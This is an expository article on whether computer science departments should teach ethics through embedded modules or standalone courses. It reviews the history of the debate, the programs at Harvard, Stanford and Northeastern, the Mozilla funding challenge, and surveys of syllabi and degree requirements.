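# Embedded ethics modules and standalone ethics courses in computer science education

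## The two formats and the arguments for each

Computer science departments teach ethics in two main formats. A standalone course, required or elective, is mainly about the ethics or social effects of computing. An ethics module is one or two class sessions on an ethical question, often with an assignment, inside a technical course such as databases or machine learning. Embedded ethics means placing such modules in technical courses across a whole degree. Embedded EthiCS is one such program, which Harvard started in 2017.

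Many departments use both formats. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2019) explains that Harvard's modules grew out of student demand for two elective courses, one on privacy and one on the design of intelligent systems. So the argument is mostly about what each format can do on its own and which to pick when a department can only manage one.

### From 1972 to the scandals of 2018

Norman Nielsen gave a paper on social responsibility and computer education in 1972 at SIGCSE, the main US conference on computing education. In their systematic review, *Teaching Ethics in Computing*, Brown, Xie and colleagues count at least 40 years of published research on the subject. US accreditation standards have included the social side of computing since 1987, and in 1991 the two main professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, put social, ethical and professional issues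 into their model curriculum. But Huff and Martin (1995), in *Computing Consequences*, complained that the 1991 curriculum gave teachers little idea of how to teach these issues.

It was also unclear who should teach ethics to computing students. In 1994 the philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin debated whether it should be philosophers or computer scientists. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, cite Johnson's article for the worry that computing faculty may lack the training to teach an ethics course alone. Martin chaired Project ImpactCS, a curriculum project funded by the National Science Foundation that began the same year, and Johnson sat on its steering committee. The project's organizers saw the same lack of expertise and planned to fix it by training computing faculty.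 Computer scientists seem to have ended up with the job. Grace Barkhuff's survey of undergraduate programs, described in Georgia Tech's *Surveys Show High Demand for Ethics in Computer Science Programs* (2024), found that people inside the computer science department typically teach ethics.

The ImpactCS committee had little disagreement about format. Its second report, *Implementing the Tenth Strand* (Martin, Huff and colleagues, 1996), recommended both a required course and modules in core courses. If a department could do only one, the committee preferred modules. It acknowledged a weakness in each format. A separate course requires only one faculty member to know the material, while modules depend on enough faculty members treating ethics as a significant part of their own courses.

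*On Teaching Computer Ethics within a Computer Science Department* (Quinn, 2006) reports Quinn's 2005 poll of 50 accredited US programs. Of these, 55% required their own ethics course, 15% sent students to another department (usually philosophy), and 30% covered ethics in technical courses.

Throughout this period, ethics teachers faced the objection that ethics is "not computer science". Huff and Martin heard it from students who thought their job was to do what an employer wanted, and Quinn heard it from colleagues who felt that computing professors had no business teaching values. Quinn's answer, which he took from the philosopher James Moor, is that they already teach values whenever they explain why a clear, well-documented program is better than a messy one that runs. The discomfort is therefore with *moral* values, and Quinn points out that computer scientists also argue without proofs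 about other things, such as which programming language is best.

The public scandals of 2017 and 2018 included Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car. *Ethics Education in Context* (Skirpan, Beard and colleagues, 2018) opens with privacy violations inside Uber, the spread of fake news and racial bias in the software that courts use to assess risk. Such cases made it much harder for computer science departments to treat ethics as someone else's responsibility, though they didn't settle which format is better.

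### The case for embedding

Advocates of embedding often run several claims together, and these need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that students forget about ethics when a technical problem absorbs them. Grosz and colleagues saw this repeatedly in the two Harvard electives, even among students who cared a lot about ethical reasoning. This is a classroom observation, not a measurement, though many teachers would probably recognize it. But those electives already combined ethics with technical methods. If students lose sight of ethics there, a guest session two weeks before the design project may not help much either. The observation better supports putting an ethical question into the design task itself, which some modules do.

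A related claim is that repeated exposure forms a habit. Grosz and colleagues expect the effects of the modules to compound, and do not expect any single module to produce an ethically minded designer. The idea is older than their program. *From Awareness to Action*, the final ImpactCS report, laid out a progression through the degree from awareness of the issues to decision-making and then to responsible action. Grosz and colleagues call the habit claim a hypothesis, and add that short surveys before and after a single course are a poor way to test it because each intervention is so small. Kopec and colleagues, who run modules at Northeastern University and want them to work, described the whole case for embedding in their introduction as "compelling but merely theoretical".

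A separate ethics course may also make ethics look like a side issue, a general theme that Skirpan and colleagues find in the earlier literature. *Refactoring Computing Ethics at Illinois*, a 2021 essay by Irlbeck and six fellow students at the University of Illinois, reports that many of their peers shrug off the one required ethics course as a "blow-off" class. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is relevant because the claim is about how students see the course.

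Students can also come to see embedded modules as peripheral to a course. At Harvard, Grosz and colleagues found that students regarded a module as core content when its assignment counted toward the grade and the regular professor was in the room. If a visitor leads an ungraded session while the professor is away, students presumably regard it as peripheral.

The final argument for modules is that a full curriculum has no room for another course, while modules need no new slot in the timetable. Kopec and colleagues start from the premise that computing degrees are so packed that departments leave ethics courses out, and then have no specialist to teach one if they change their minds.

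Embedded modules still take teaching hours, though. The ImpactCS committee wanted at least 15 lecture hours and 25 laboratory hours on the basics, plus another 10 to 15 lecture hours on topics such as privacy and safety-critical systems. It considered this equivalent to another three-credit required course, at a minimum, and planned to take an hour or two from each computer science course. Even at two hours per course, a student would need at least 13 courses with modules to reach 25 lecture hours. So a department that embeds ethics thoroughly gives up about as much teaching time as one that adds a course, although it is easier to get faculty to approve because each instructor gives up only a little time. A department that embeds lightly does save time, but this weakens the claim that modules build a habit.

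### The case for a standalone course

The most obvious advantage of a separate course is time. Huff and Martin thought that without a separate course, students would not give social and ethical issues enough scrutiny. Quinn had taught such a course nine times at Oregon State University. In his most popular exercise, students work through the fatal accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Some groups defend the technician, the hospital or the programmer, while others act as "moral prosecutors" against each of them. The groups prepare for 15 to 20 minutes before they argue in front of the class, sometimes to a jury of other students. For his term paper, students analyze a real issue under a theory that judges acts by their consequences, then under one that does not, and then pick a side and defend it. A module could fit the role-play, but it would hardly have room for the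 theories, a draft of the argument and feedback on it as well.

Huff and Martin argued that a full course also builds faculty expertise, because the department has to hire and keep people who know the field, and these people then help colleagues who want to bring ethics into technical courses. Quinn wants computing faculty to teach the course, partly so that they get comfortable enough to raise ethical questions in their other classes. He points out that computing students take mathematics from mathematicians but also watch computing professors use it every week. If philosophers teach all the ethics, students may never see a computer scientist "doing ethics." Advocates of embedded modules also cite this concern about role models. I think the argument favors neither format, because it supports involving computing faculty, and either format can do that or fail to.

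A standalone requirement is also easier to see. Department chairs told Quinn that accreditors wanted graded student work on social and ethical issues. When ethics is spread across the curriculum, a chair can't easily guarantee that every instructor assigns such work, let alone collect it. Several departments had created their course for this reason. Quinn found the motive a bit disappointing, but the concern is serious, because a module can disappear unnoticed when a new instructor takes over the course.

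A standalone course can also cover subjects that don't fit naturally into a technical course. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society made this argument in the *Social Issues and Professional Practice* chapter of their 2013 curriculum guidelines, naming the social context of computing, the tools of ethical analysis, professional ethics and intellectual property as topics that other courses don't readily accommodate. Much of the law is also hard to fit in, as is political economy, which covers who owns the systems, who profits from them and how governments regulate them. A databases course can cover privacy law but has no obvious place for whistle-blowing or the economics of the software industry.

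Most of these authors want the course as well as modules. The 2013 guidelines call for one required course along with short modules elsewhere, and describe a standalone course by itself as "explicitly against the spirit of the recommendations". The argument for using both is that each format supplies something the other needs. For Huff and Martin, the course supplies the experts who support the modules. In the Illinois students' proposal, modules in the early years would introduce topics such as biased algorithms and data privacy, so that the required course could skip the basics and serve as an ethical capstone. They also wanted the course to cover every computing major, since only about half of computing undergraduates had to take it. More recent guidance is looser. *Ethics in CS Education*, a paper on teaching the 2023 guidelines, bases the choice of approach on a program's context and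 a course's goals. The case for combining the formats is plausible, but it rests on curriculum design and teaching experience rather than a comparison of outcomes.

### Do standalone courses fail to transfer?

A common criticism of standalone courses is that students do not apply the material in their later technical work. Grosz and colleagues write that embedding addresses the "shortcomings of stand-alone courses" and cite two works for those shortcomings, the summary of a National Academy of Engineering workshop and an article by the sociologist Erin Cech. Cech's article does not establish those shortcomings.

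Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, asked how engineering students' beliefs about public welfare change during their degree, whether their programs emphasize public welfare, and whether the two are related. She surveyed more than 300 students at four institutions (NSPE, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, 2014), once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduation (EdTech Magazine, *How Technology Creates Culture Disengagement*, 2013). An earlier conference paper from the project, *Trained to Disengage*, lists the institutions as MIT, Olin College, Smith College and the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

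Students' concern for public welfare fell during their degree, and it did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. Students saw ethical and social issues as less central to their programs than mathematics and basic science. The pattern varied little across four schools with very different histories and missions.

Cech's result is worrying for engineering education, but she did not compare standalone courses with modules. She tracked engineers, whose training differs from that of computer scientists, and she measured their concern rather than what they did at work. The case for embedding is an inference from her findings. If students learn to see "technical" and "social" work as separate, teaching them together might weaken that view, and Cech herself advises in her slides putting ethics into "purely technical" courses. This makes embedding a reasonable remedy to try, but it is not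 evidence that standalone courses fail or that modules do better. A real test would require following students from both formats into later technical work, and Grosz and colleagues list a comparison with other approaches as remaining work.

### The exclusion objection

Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, object to both formats as departments usually run them. They argue that harm from computing systems comes mostly from collective failures and accepted institutional practices. Executives, sales staff and others often make the decisive choices, sometimes without telling the engineers what the system is for. Training individual engineers' moral judgment therefore misses much of the problem. It may even make things worse, because a quick ethics course encourages technologists to think they can handle the social side themselves. Raji and colleagues call this imagined,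 self-sufficient technologist the "ethical unicorn". Meanwhile, computer science still excludes the sociologists, lawyers and humanists who have studied these problems in depth.

They collected 254 AI ethics courses from 132 universities and could read the full syllabus for 84. Only five courses allowed teaching across disciplines or had prerequisites open enough for students from different majors to take the course together. None explicitly included a discussion of the limits of its own discipline's approach. The separation is mutual. Humanities and social science departments, in which they include information schools, offered about 52% of the courses and rarely assigned texts by computer scientists. This is good evidence that the disciplines have separate reading lists and classrooms. Their further claim, that ethics teaching makes no noticeable difference once students leave, has much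 weaker support. They cite a 1991 article on education and development and a 1994 study of community service among college ethics students.

Co-teaching with philosophers is the best reply that supporters of embedding have to the charge that modules are developed "for and within computer science". At Harvard, philosophers design the modules with computing faculty and lead the sessions, so the charge doesn't quite fit. Students see two disciplines at work on one problem, and Grosz and colleagues report that the philosophers learn from it as well. But the reply is partial, because philosophy is only one of the many disciplines Raji and colleagues have in mind, and a philosopher who visits for a session or two has little power over what the rest of the course treats as important. In *Integrating Social Responsibility into Core CS*, Evan Peck, who writes ethics assignments for introductory programming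 courses, favors integration but similarly sees a fundamental limit on what modules can do unless departments reorient the whole curriculum.

As a remedy, Raji and colleagues propose joint or concurrent courses across departments, with few prerequisites, in which computing students do projects with people trained in other methods. This is hard to fit into two sessions of a machine learning class. It looks more like a standalone course, though not like Quinn's, which computing faculty teach to computing majors. Such courses were rare in their sample, where an explicitly interdisciplinary effort hosted only four of the 254 courses.

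## How the programs at Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere work

The philosopher who visits a computer science course at Harvard is an advanced PhD student or postdoctoral fellow with a strong background in ethics and considerable teaching experience. The program makes this person a teaching assistant for the course. Grosz and colleagues describe the job in enough detail for another university to copy it.

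### Building a module at Harvard

Before the semester starts, the philosopher and the professor choose an ethical issue raised by something the course already teaches. This gives the philosopher time to learn the technical material, though philosophers tend to overestimate how much of it they need. Modules worked best on issues students already cared about, such as privacy.

The philosopher then designs the module in consultation with the professor. It should teach students to spot an ethical problem in a technology, to reason about it with ideas from moral philosophy and to explain their position to others. The philosopher leads one or two class meetings, which include lecturing and short exercises. In a course on designing interactive systems, students played software developers deciding whether to redesign their company's website for people with disabilities, even if they had to do the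 work in their own time. Students who are used to problem sets with one right answer often have trouble when several answers are acceptable, so the philosopher also shows them how to argue about such a problem.

The next step is an assignment and a plan for grading it. In a course on networks, students wrote a short essay proposing a way to suppress fake news and arguing whether Facebook was obligated to use it. The interactive systems course built its assignment into the final design project, where students had to say whether they would be obligated to make their own product inclusive if they sold it. The philosopher, the regular teaching assistants or the students themselves grade the work, depending on the size of the class.

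The professor helps design the module, attends the session, makes the assignment count toward the grade and brings up ethical issues at other points in the course. Grosz and colleagues put the typical time at three hours. The philosopher does most of the work, which is the main reason modules take little of the computer science department's time. One philosopher can handle three or four modules a term at 14 to 20 hours a week, or roughly 45 to 90 hours per module over a 13-week term.

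At Harvard, a single PhD student developed modules for four courses in spring 2017. By the end of the third semester, the pilot had covered 14 courses. The philosophy department needs its PhD students to teach its own courses and could not supply enough of them for a full program, so the program began to hire postdoctoral fellows. By spring 2023 it had reached 9,500 students through 47 courses, according to Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023).

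### A module on discrimination in machine learning

The module in Harvard's introductory machine learning course begins with a short presentation on theories of wrongful discrimination. Students then discuss an employer whose hiring practices have results that correlate with applicants' race. The practices have a sound business rationale but also stem from historical injustice. Under an anti-classification theory, discrimination means treating people differently because of their race or a similar trait, so an employer who never looks at race may have done nothing wrong. Under an anti-subordination theory, the test is whether a practice helps keep a disadvantaged group down, and the same employer looks much worse.

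The class then applies this distinction to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime and that judges have used in parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica objected that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. The tool's developer replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups, and both claims can be true. Grosz and colleagues have students think through a 2016 "impossibility" result by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, which shows that several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once except in special cases.

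A made-up example shows how such a conflict arises. Two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 40 | 16 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
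| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The tool treats the groups alike by the first two measures, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second. The difference in reoffending rates causes this gap. Given the two 80% figures, the rate of wrongful flags must be 0.2 × *r* / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of a group that reoffends. That rate is 20% when *r* is 0.5 and 5% when *r* is 0.2.

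A designer could equalize the rates of wrongful flags by flagging 12 more non-reoffenders in the second group, which would raise its rate to 20% as well. But then only half of the flags in that group would be correct. More accurate predictions would shrink the gap, but only perfect predictions or equal reoffending rates would close it. So the designer has to decide which kind of fairness matters most, and philosophy helps with that decision. Someone with an anti-subordination view, for example, will probably worry most about the wrongful flags if the first group is already disadvantaged.

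For the assignment, students must design a hiring algorithm that reduces disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group, even without intent to discriminate) and produces good outcomes in the labor market. They must also defend their choices.

### How Harvard students reacted

After each pilot session, the program gave students a short survey. In every course with published results, at least 80% agreed that the session was interesting. The 2018 version of *Embedded EthiCS* gives figures for nine of the 14 courses, excluding machine learning. Interest is also a fairly weak measure of a session's value. In the introductory artificial intelligence course, 80% found the session interesting, but only 60% agreed that it helped them think more clearly about the moral issues.

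Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, published a less flattering account in April 2023. In *What’s Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, Lattman described a session in CS 51, a programming course, that about 50 of the nearly 200 students attended. The philosopher spent the first 20 minutes on what "responsible" means, then asked what a software engineer who foresees that a design choice will cause harm should do. Lattman wrote the 400-word essay quickly because the answer seemed obvious (don't make that choice), but still didn't know how to foresee harm or what to do if a manager insisted. Another student complained that the "correct answer" was usually clear from the start. A third remembered a machine learning module with a flow chart and a philosophical concept that had nothing to do with the course.

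Other students whom Lattman interviewed liked the sessions. Alison Simmons, the philosopher who co-directs the program, replied that feedback had been "extremely positive." She said Harvard could not afford a full set of team-taught seminars, so it chose a format that could grow. She also said that measuring the program's success will take time, because the real test is what students do in industry. The computer scientist Salil Vadhan wrote that students in his algorithms course seemed to welcome a break from technical material. The homework included a problem on modeling some of the module's ideas of fairness mathematically.

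CS 51 was also in the pilot, where 95% of survey respondents called the session interesting and 98% said it helped them think more clearly. These ratings don't contradict the Crimson's account, because students who skip a session probably don't fill in its survey, so a module can get excellent ratings from a quarter of the class. The two sessions were also years apart, and the teaching may have changed.

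The assignments may be part of the explanation. Wang (2023), in *Beyond Embedding Ethics*, a Crimson opinion column, quotes a CS 51 student whose module essay was never graded and a student in another course who skipped an ungraded module. The program's founders had already learned in the pilot that students take graded modules more seriously. The program's director told Wang that professors have limited time to integrate the material. A handful of interviews can't show how common these lapses are, but they suggest that a pilot's good conditions are hard to maintain across dozens of courses. But grading wouldn't fix a module with an obvious answer. The fairness problem is better because a student who wants to be fair still has to choose between two kinds of fairness.

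The director also told Wang that adding a faculty post in each department to teach computing ethics courses would solve "a lot of problems". So even Harvard's flagship module program seems to need some full courses alongside it.

### Stanford runs both formats

Stanford already had standalone ethics courses when it started its modules. Terry Winograd and Helen Nissenbaum began the computer science department's first ethics course in 1986, according to Stanford Engineering's *How the Computer Science Department is teaching ethics to its students*. In 2020, while the department was preparing its modules, every computer science major in the engineering school also had to take at least one course in a category called Technology in Society, much of which dealt with ethical issues.

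Stanford's CS 182, Ethics, Public Policy and Technological Change, is the best-known of the newer standalone courses. The computer scientist Mehran Sahami teaches it with two political scientists, Rob Reich and Jeremy Weinstein, a former Obama administration official. In one assignment, students write a memo advising Stanford officials on whether to switch to a fleet of self-driving vehicles on campus. They have to consider which values, such as privacy or efficiency, should take priority, and who should decide. Stanford News' *Stanford tech ethics course urges students to move responsibly* lists the course under several departments, including philosophy and political science. That makes it one of the few courses close to what Raji and colleagues recommend.

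Stanford's modules began in fall 2020, at first under the name of Harvard's program, Embedded EthiCS. According to Stanford's page on its Embedded Ethics program, postdoctoral fellows at the university's ethics center work with computer science faculty and graduate students on lectures, homework and assessments. The program concentrates on the core undergraduate courses, which thousands of students take each year. Students can't avoid a module in a required course by choosing a different course, as they could with an elective.

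At Stanford, Sahami and Reich lead the modules and also teach CS 182, a standalone course. Sahami said at a 2023 conference on embedded ethics that ethics "cannot be just a class on the side", but his teaching of CS 182 suggests that he was not rejecting standalone courses. The modules reach students who would never choose an ethics elective, and the course has time for policy and politics.

A standalone course can also draw complaints of shallowness. In *CS182*, a Stanford Review opinion piece, a student who took the course's first offering in 2019 praises the professors' intentions but argues that the course fails to get students to engage deeply with technology or ethics. This is one student's view of an early version, but it is similar enough to the Crimson's complaints to suggest that the format isn't the whole problem.

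### Northeastern's cheaper model

Harvard's advice could discourage universities with less money. Grosz and colleagues call it "crucial" that professors participate fully in designing modules and are personally involved in the sessions. They also want funding for teaching assistants and postdoctoral fellows, including senior fellows who can train the others. Kopec and colleagues tested both recommendations against their program at Northeastern, which has no doctoral program in philosophy.

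Two permanent teaching faculty, Meica Magnani and Vance Ricks, run Northeastern's modules. Both hold joint appointments in philosophy and computer science, and the modules count as one course in their teaching load each semester. In fall 2021 they taught modules in seven sections of five courses, with a starting enrollment of 462.

Magnani's module in the artificial intelligence course took two sessions of 100 minutes. Students first tried the Moral Machine, an MIT website where users choose whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't spare everyone. They then discussed whether a survey of public intuitions is a good guide to designing such a car. Magnani taught them to list the people whom a system affects, work out what each has at stake and look for conflicts. In the second session, small groups looked for sources of bias in facial recognition and in software that screens families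 for child welfare agencies. The regular problem set included a similar analysis of one application, which took about an hour. Computer science teaching assistants graded it with Magnani's rubric.

Because of the pandemic, some modules had very little input from the computer science instructors, and not every instructor took an active part in the sessions. The program's own student survey still had positive results, so Kopec and colleagues conclude that a program can succeed largely without the professors' help in design. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that such help is "crucial", at least if success means what their survey measured. But they did not compare modules with and without an involved professor, and some of the 2021 modules revised earlier ones that computer science instructors had helped build. They also think closer involvement would improve the program.

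Their reply on funding is stronger. Permanent teachers can fit modules into an ordinary teaching load, and they don't leave when a fellowship ends. But the program began with outside grant money in 2019, and three postdoctoral researchers had been on its team at various times. So Northeastern shows that an established program can run without postdoctoral fellows, but it is weaker evidence that a university could start one that way. Kopec and colleagues also say that Northeastern's assignments are probably much more modest than those elsewhere, because it has no philosophy graduate students to grade them.

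### The Responsible Computer Science Challenge

Northeastern's grant came from the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, which Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies launched in October 2018. According to Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science*, they offered up to $3.5 million in two stages. Teams could receive up to $150,000 each in the first stage to develop and pilot ways of putting ethics into existing undergraduate courses, and up to $200,000 each in the second to spread the most promising results.

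In 2019 the judges chose 17 first-stage winners, who shared $2.4 million. Their computer science programs ranged from 87 to 3,650 students, according to Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*. Harvard won money to expand its public collection of modules. Many of the other projects did not depend on a visiting philosopher. Georgia Tech proposed role-playing games about how a technology such as facial recognition might affect a community. Columbia planned an "ethical companion" to the usual textbook, with case studies and problem sets. At the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, "red teams" would look for harm that other students' projects might cause.

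When the first group of winners met in November 2022, the Mozilla Foundation credited them with more than 100 distinct classes for more than 15,000 students. In the same announcement, it credited the University of California, Berkeley, alone with reaching 20,000 students, so the total can't be right as it stands. Even a correct total would include students who skipped the session or left the homework blank, and it wouldn't show whether anyone learned anything. At Bemidji State University, a panel of experts carried out more than 40 evaluations to judge the quality of modules, but these assessed the teaching materials rather than student learning.

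The competition for embedding ethics also helped some winners create standalone courses. Buffalo started one called Machine Learning and Society, and Colby College made its computing ethics course one of two required courses in a new AI concentration. Faculty who have built several modules may well have enough material and confidence to teach a whole course.

Programs also grew outside the United States. The University of Toronto's began as a two-year pilot in 2020 and reached 400 computer science students in its first year. By 2024, annual enrollment in computer science courses with its modules had passed 8,000, according to the university's *Initiative trains U of T students to integrate ethical considerations*. This figure counts enrollments, so a student who takes two such courses is counted twice.

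### The programs in 2025 and 2026

At Harvard, demand from professors now exceeds what the program can supply. The director says in the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) that the founders once had to work hard to persuade computer scientists to give up class time, but that ChatGPT changed this. The program now places more emphasis on AI. In one recent module, students discussed a 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a self-driving car dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path, and asked how to design cars for accidents they can't avoid.

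The number of fellows limits how many modules Harvard can offer. Harvard's advertisement for 2025–26, *Embedded EthiCS Postdoctoral Fellowship in Philosophy*, lists three vacancies "pending funding and program needs". Fellows spend half their time on the program and can stay for at most three years. At the pilot's rate, three fellows could cover nine to twelve courses a term, or fewer if they also spend time training others and helping other universities.

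One way around this limit, which Harvard had begun to test by 2022, is to have computer science instructors lead established modules with a fellow's help. CS50, the introductory course, is too big for a full discussion, so its staff and the philosophers put short explanations and questions into the problem sets. After writing code to recover deleted data, for example, students describe a case in which doing so might violate someone's privacy. These exercises cover much less than a class session would, but they raise the ethical question while students are working on the code.

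Harvard also trains other universities. With money from the National Science Foundation, it has helped nine members of an alliance of Hispanic-serving institutions pilot programs on the ethics of AI. The director says that a week of training gives a team the tools to start, and recommends modules because universities can introduce them without waiting for new hires or course approvals. This is an advantage when the technology changes quickly, but universities still need funding for the people who will teach the modules.

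Stanford's program is also still hiring. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society announced three or four posts for 2026–27 in its *Application Process for Embedded Ethics Fellowship*. These fellows, too, work half-time on the program. They develop and teach modules and train the computer science course assistants.

Mozilla's competition, now called the Responsible Computing Challenge, has expanded to Kenya and India and added 15 US projects in 2023. For 2026, Mozilla and the Mellon Foundation planned ten more US grants of up to $125,000 each over two years, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity*. The funders want projects that connect computing with the humanities and social sciences and involve local community organizations. This partly answers the objection that computer scientists teach ethics without the people who study the social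 side of computing. A standalone ethics course is eligible only if it is part of a wider change to the curriculum.

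## What courses teach and what degrees require

Harvard, Stanford and Northeastern have described their programs in detail, but most computing students study elsewhere. To study more universities, some researchers collect syllabi to see what instructors plan to cover in ethics courses. Others read degree requirements to see whether students have to take any ethics, but neither method shows what students learn.

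### What the syllabi cover

*What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020), the best-known syllabus analysis, started with a crowdsourced list of 202 technology ethics courses and coded 115 syllabi by hand for topics and goals. Law and policy appeared in 66 syllabi, privacy and surveillance in 61, philosophy in 61, inequality and justice in 59, and AI and algorithms in 55. No topic was close to universal, and 54 syllabi had no philosophy topic at all. The analysis predates ChatGPT, and AI is almost certainly more common in these courses now.

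Law and policy ranked first, which fits the argument that a separate course has room for subjects with no obvious place in a technical one. But Fiesler and colleagues looked mostly at standalone courses, so they can't show that modules neglect the law.

Of the 115 syllabi, 100 stated learning goals, and some stated several. Critique was a goal in 71 of them and spotting ethical issues in 36. Creating solutions was a goal in only 21, and applying rules in 10. I would be careful about using these counts to argue for embedding, whose supporters want graduates who can design better systems as well as critique them. Harvard's stated goals for a module also leave out creating a solution, though some of its assignments require one, and a course can include a design project that its stated goals don't mention.

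Computer science departments hosted the most courses, 67 of the 202, but more instructors held degrees in philosophy. People with philosophy degrees taught 40 of the courses, at least 14 of them outside philosophy departments, which hosted only 26. A later study of degree requirements, *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), gives computer science's share of the courses as 58%. The correct share is 33%, and the 58% seems to come from dividing the 67 courses by the 115 syllabi.

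Fiesler and colleagues did not claim their list was representative. Instructors who add a course to a public list are probably more enthusiastic than average, and a department that teaches no ethics has nothing to add. The study is good evidence of how varied these courses are, but weak evidence of how common any practice is across universities.

The study by Fiesler and colleagues also doesn't test which format works better. They recommend teaching ethics in technical courses as well as in separate ones, but this is their judgment as educators, since counting topics in standalone courses doesn't measure what modules would add. The Responsible Computer Science Challenge, which paid universities to embed ethics, partly funded the study. The recommendation matches the funder's aims, though the funding is no reason to doubt the counts.

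### Disagreement about what "ethics" means

Like the syllabi, the research literature varies. Brown and colleagues searched six computing education conferences and journals for papers that mention ethics, and found 592. They kept the 100 that describe a real example of teaching ethics to post-secondary students, the latest from 2022. Only 41 of these explained what they meant by "ethics".

Ethics had quite different meanings in those 41. Five drew on several theories from Western philosophy, such as judging acts by their consequences or by duties. Three described ethics as people doing the right thing. Others tied it to one area of computing, such as copyright, hacking or battlefield robots, or to technology's effects on society.

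The figure of 41 reflects how people write papers as well as how they teach. Most of the papers came from a conference that typically limits them to six pages, and an instructor may have given students a definition that the paper left out. On the other hand, the reviewers counted even brief definitions.

Differences in subject matter make the two formats harder to compare. If one instructor embeds a session on copyright in a programming course and another teaches a semester on justice and technology, any difference between their students at the end may have little to do with the format. A fair comparison would have to hold the subject roughly constant, and most of these papers don't give enough information to do that.

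### How many degrees require ethics

Weichert and colleagues found that 33% of 250 computer science degrees required an ethics course. Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, found that 55% of US programs required some ethics. These recent findings are compatible because the studies counted different things at different universities.

Weichert and colleagues counted only standalone courses. A course qualified if it was mainly about the ethical, legal, policy or social side of computing and had a fixed subject. General ethics courses and technical courses that include some ethics didn't qualify. So a university that taught ethics in every technical course but had no separate course would count as offering nothing. Weichert and colleagues acknowledge that they may undercount such programs.

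The researchers sampled universities from the top 200 of the 2024 QS ranking for computer science and added the remaining US universities in the top research category, known as R1. They read the degree requirements on each university's website and excluded universities that had none in English. The final sample had 145 US universities and 105 from 32 other countries.

| | US public | US private | Outside the US | All |
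|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 106 | 39 | 105 | 250 |
| Require an ethics course | 45% | 26% | 24% | 33% |
| Offer one without requiring it | 20% | 38% | 14% | 20% |
| Offer none | 35% | 36% | 62% | 46% |

Barkhuff and Zegura instead drew a random sample of 100 four-year programs at public and nonprofit US colleges, including the small colleges that earlier studies tended to miss. They counted an ethics requirement in either format. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true share of programs with a requirement is probably between 45% and 65%.

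Part of the gap disappears if one looks only at the United States, where 58 of the 145 universities in Weichert and colleagues' sample, or 40%, required a course. The US samples still differ, so the remaining 15 points may not be the share of programs that require ethics only through embedded teaching. Weichert and colleagues' sample consists almost entirely of large research universities, while the other covers all kinds of colleges. Barkhuff and Zegura found that research classification and accreditation were major factors in whether a program required ethics. If research universities require ethics more often, as this suggests, then fewer than 40% of all US programs probably require a standalone course, and embedding accounts for more than 15 points. Only a study that reports both formats separately for the same programs could settle this.

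The same problem affects comparisons over time. In Quinn's 2005 poll, 55% of accredited US programs required their own ethics course, and the 2026 figure is also 55%, but the match is a coincidence. Quinn's figure counts only accredited programs that required their own course, and all the other programs in the poll also covered ethics in some way. Weichert and colleagues also note that Quinn's sample was mostly smaller public universities. So we can't tell from the two figures whether ethics requirements have become more or less common.

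Outside the United States, the choice of measure matters at least as much. Weichert and colleagues found no standalone course at 62% of non-US universities, but they also cite a survey by Stavrakakis and colleagues in which only 36% of 61 universities in 23 European countries taught no computer ethics in any form. Universities that care about ethics were probably more likely to answer the survey, which would make that figure too low. Of the universities that taught none, 73% cited a lack of time, 73% a lack of available staff, and half a lack of expertise among their staff. Weichert and colleagues point out that many degrees outside the United States take three years and leave little or no room for electives, so embedding ethics in existing courses may help these universities most.

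Highly ranked US universities were less likely to offer an ethics course. Of the 26 in the top 100 of the QS ranking, 14 had none, compared with 5 of the 17 ranked 101 to 200. Weichert and colleagues find this worrying, but the numbers are small, and some of these universities may teach ethics through modules, which the study could not detect.

Master's programs also require ethics less often than their administrators think they should. Georgia Tech reports that Barkhuff surveyed associate chairs and deans at 81 US computing programs, and 72% thought master's students should have to study ethics, but only 46% said their institution required a course. One reason they gave for not requiring one was that faculty think undergraduate degrees cover ethics well enough. But if Barkhuff and Zegura are right, nearly half of US bachelor's programs don't require any ethics.

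### Where the modules are missing

Counting the technical courses that include ethics is much harder, because a module may appear as one line in a syllabus or not at all. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Saltz and colleagues in which only 12% of technical machine learning courses had any ethics content. The study came early in the embedding movement, and machine learning is one of the easiest subjects in which to find an ethical question.

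Dougherty, who teaches at the US Military Academy, looked for a computer science subject without embedded ethics modules. He sorted the modules in Harvard's public collection from spring 2017 to fall 2023 by the subfield of their course. Every major undergraduate subfield except the theory of computation had at least one.

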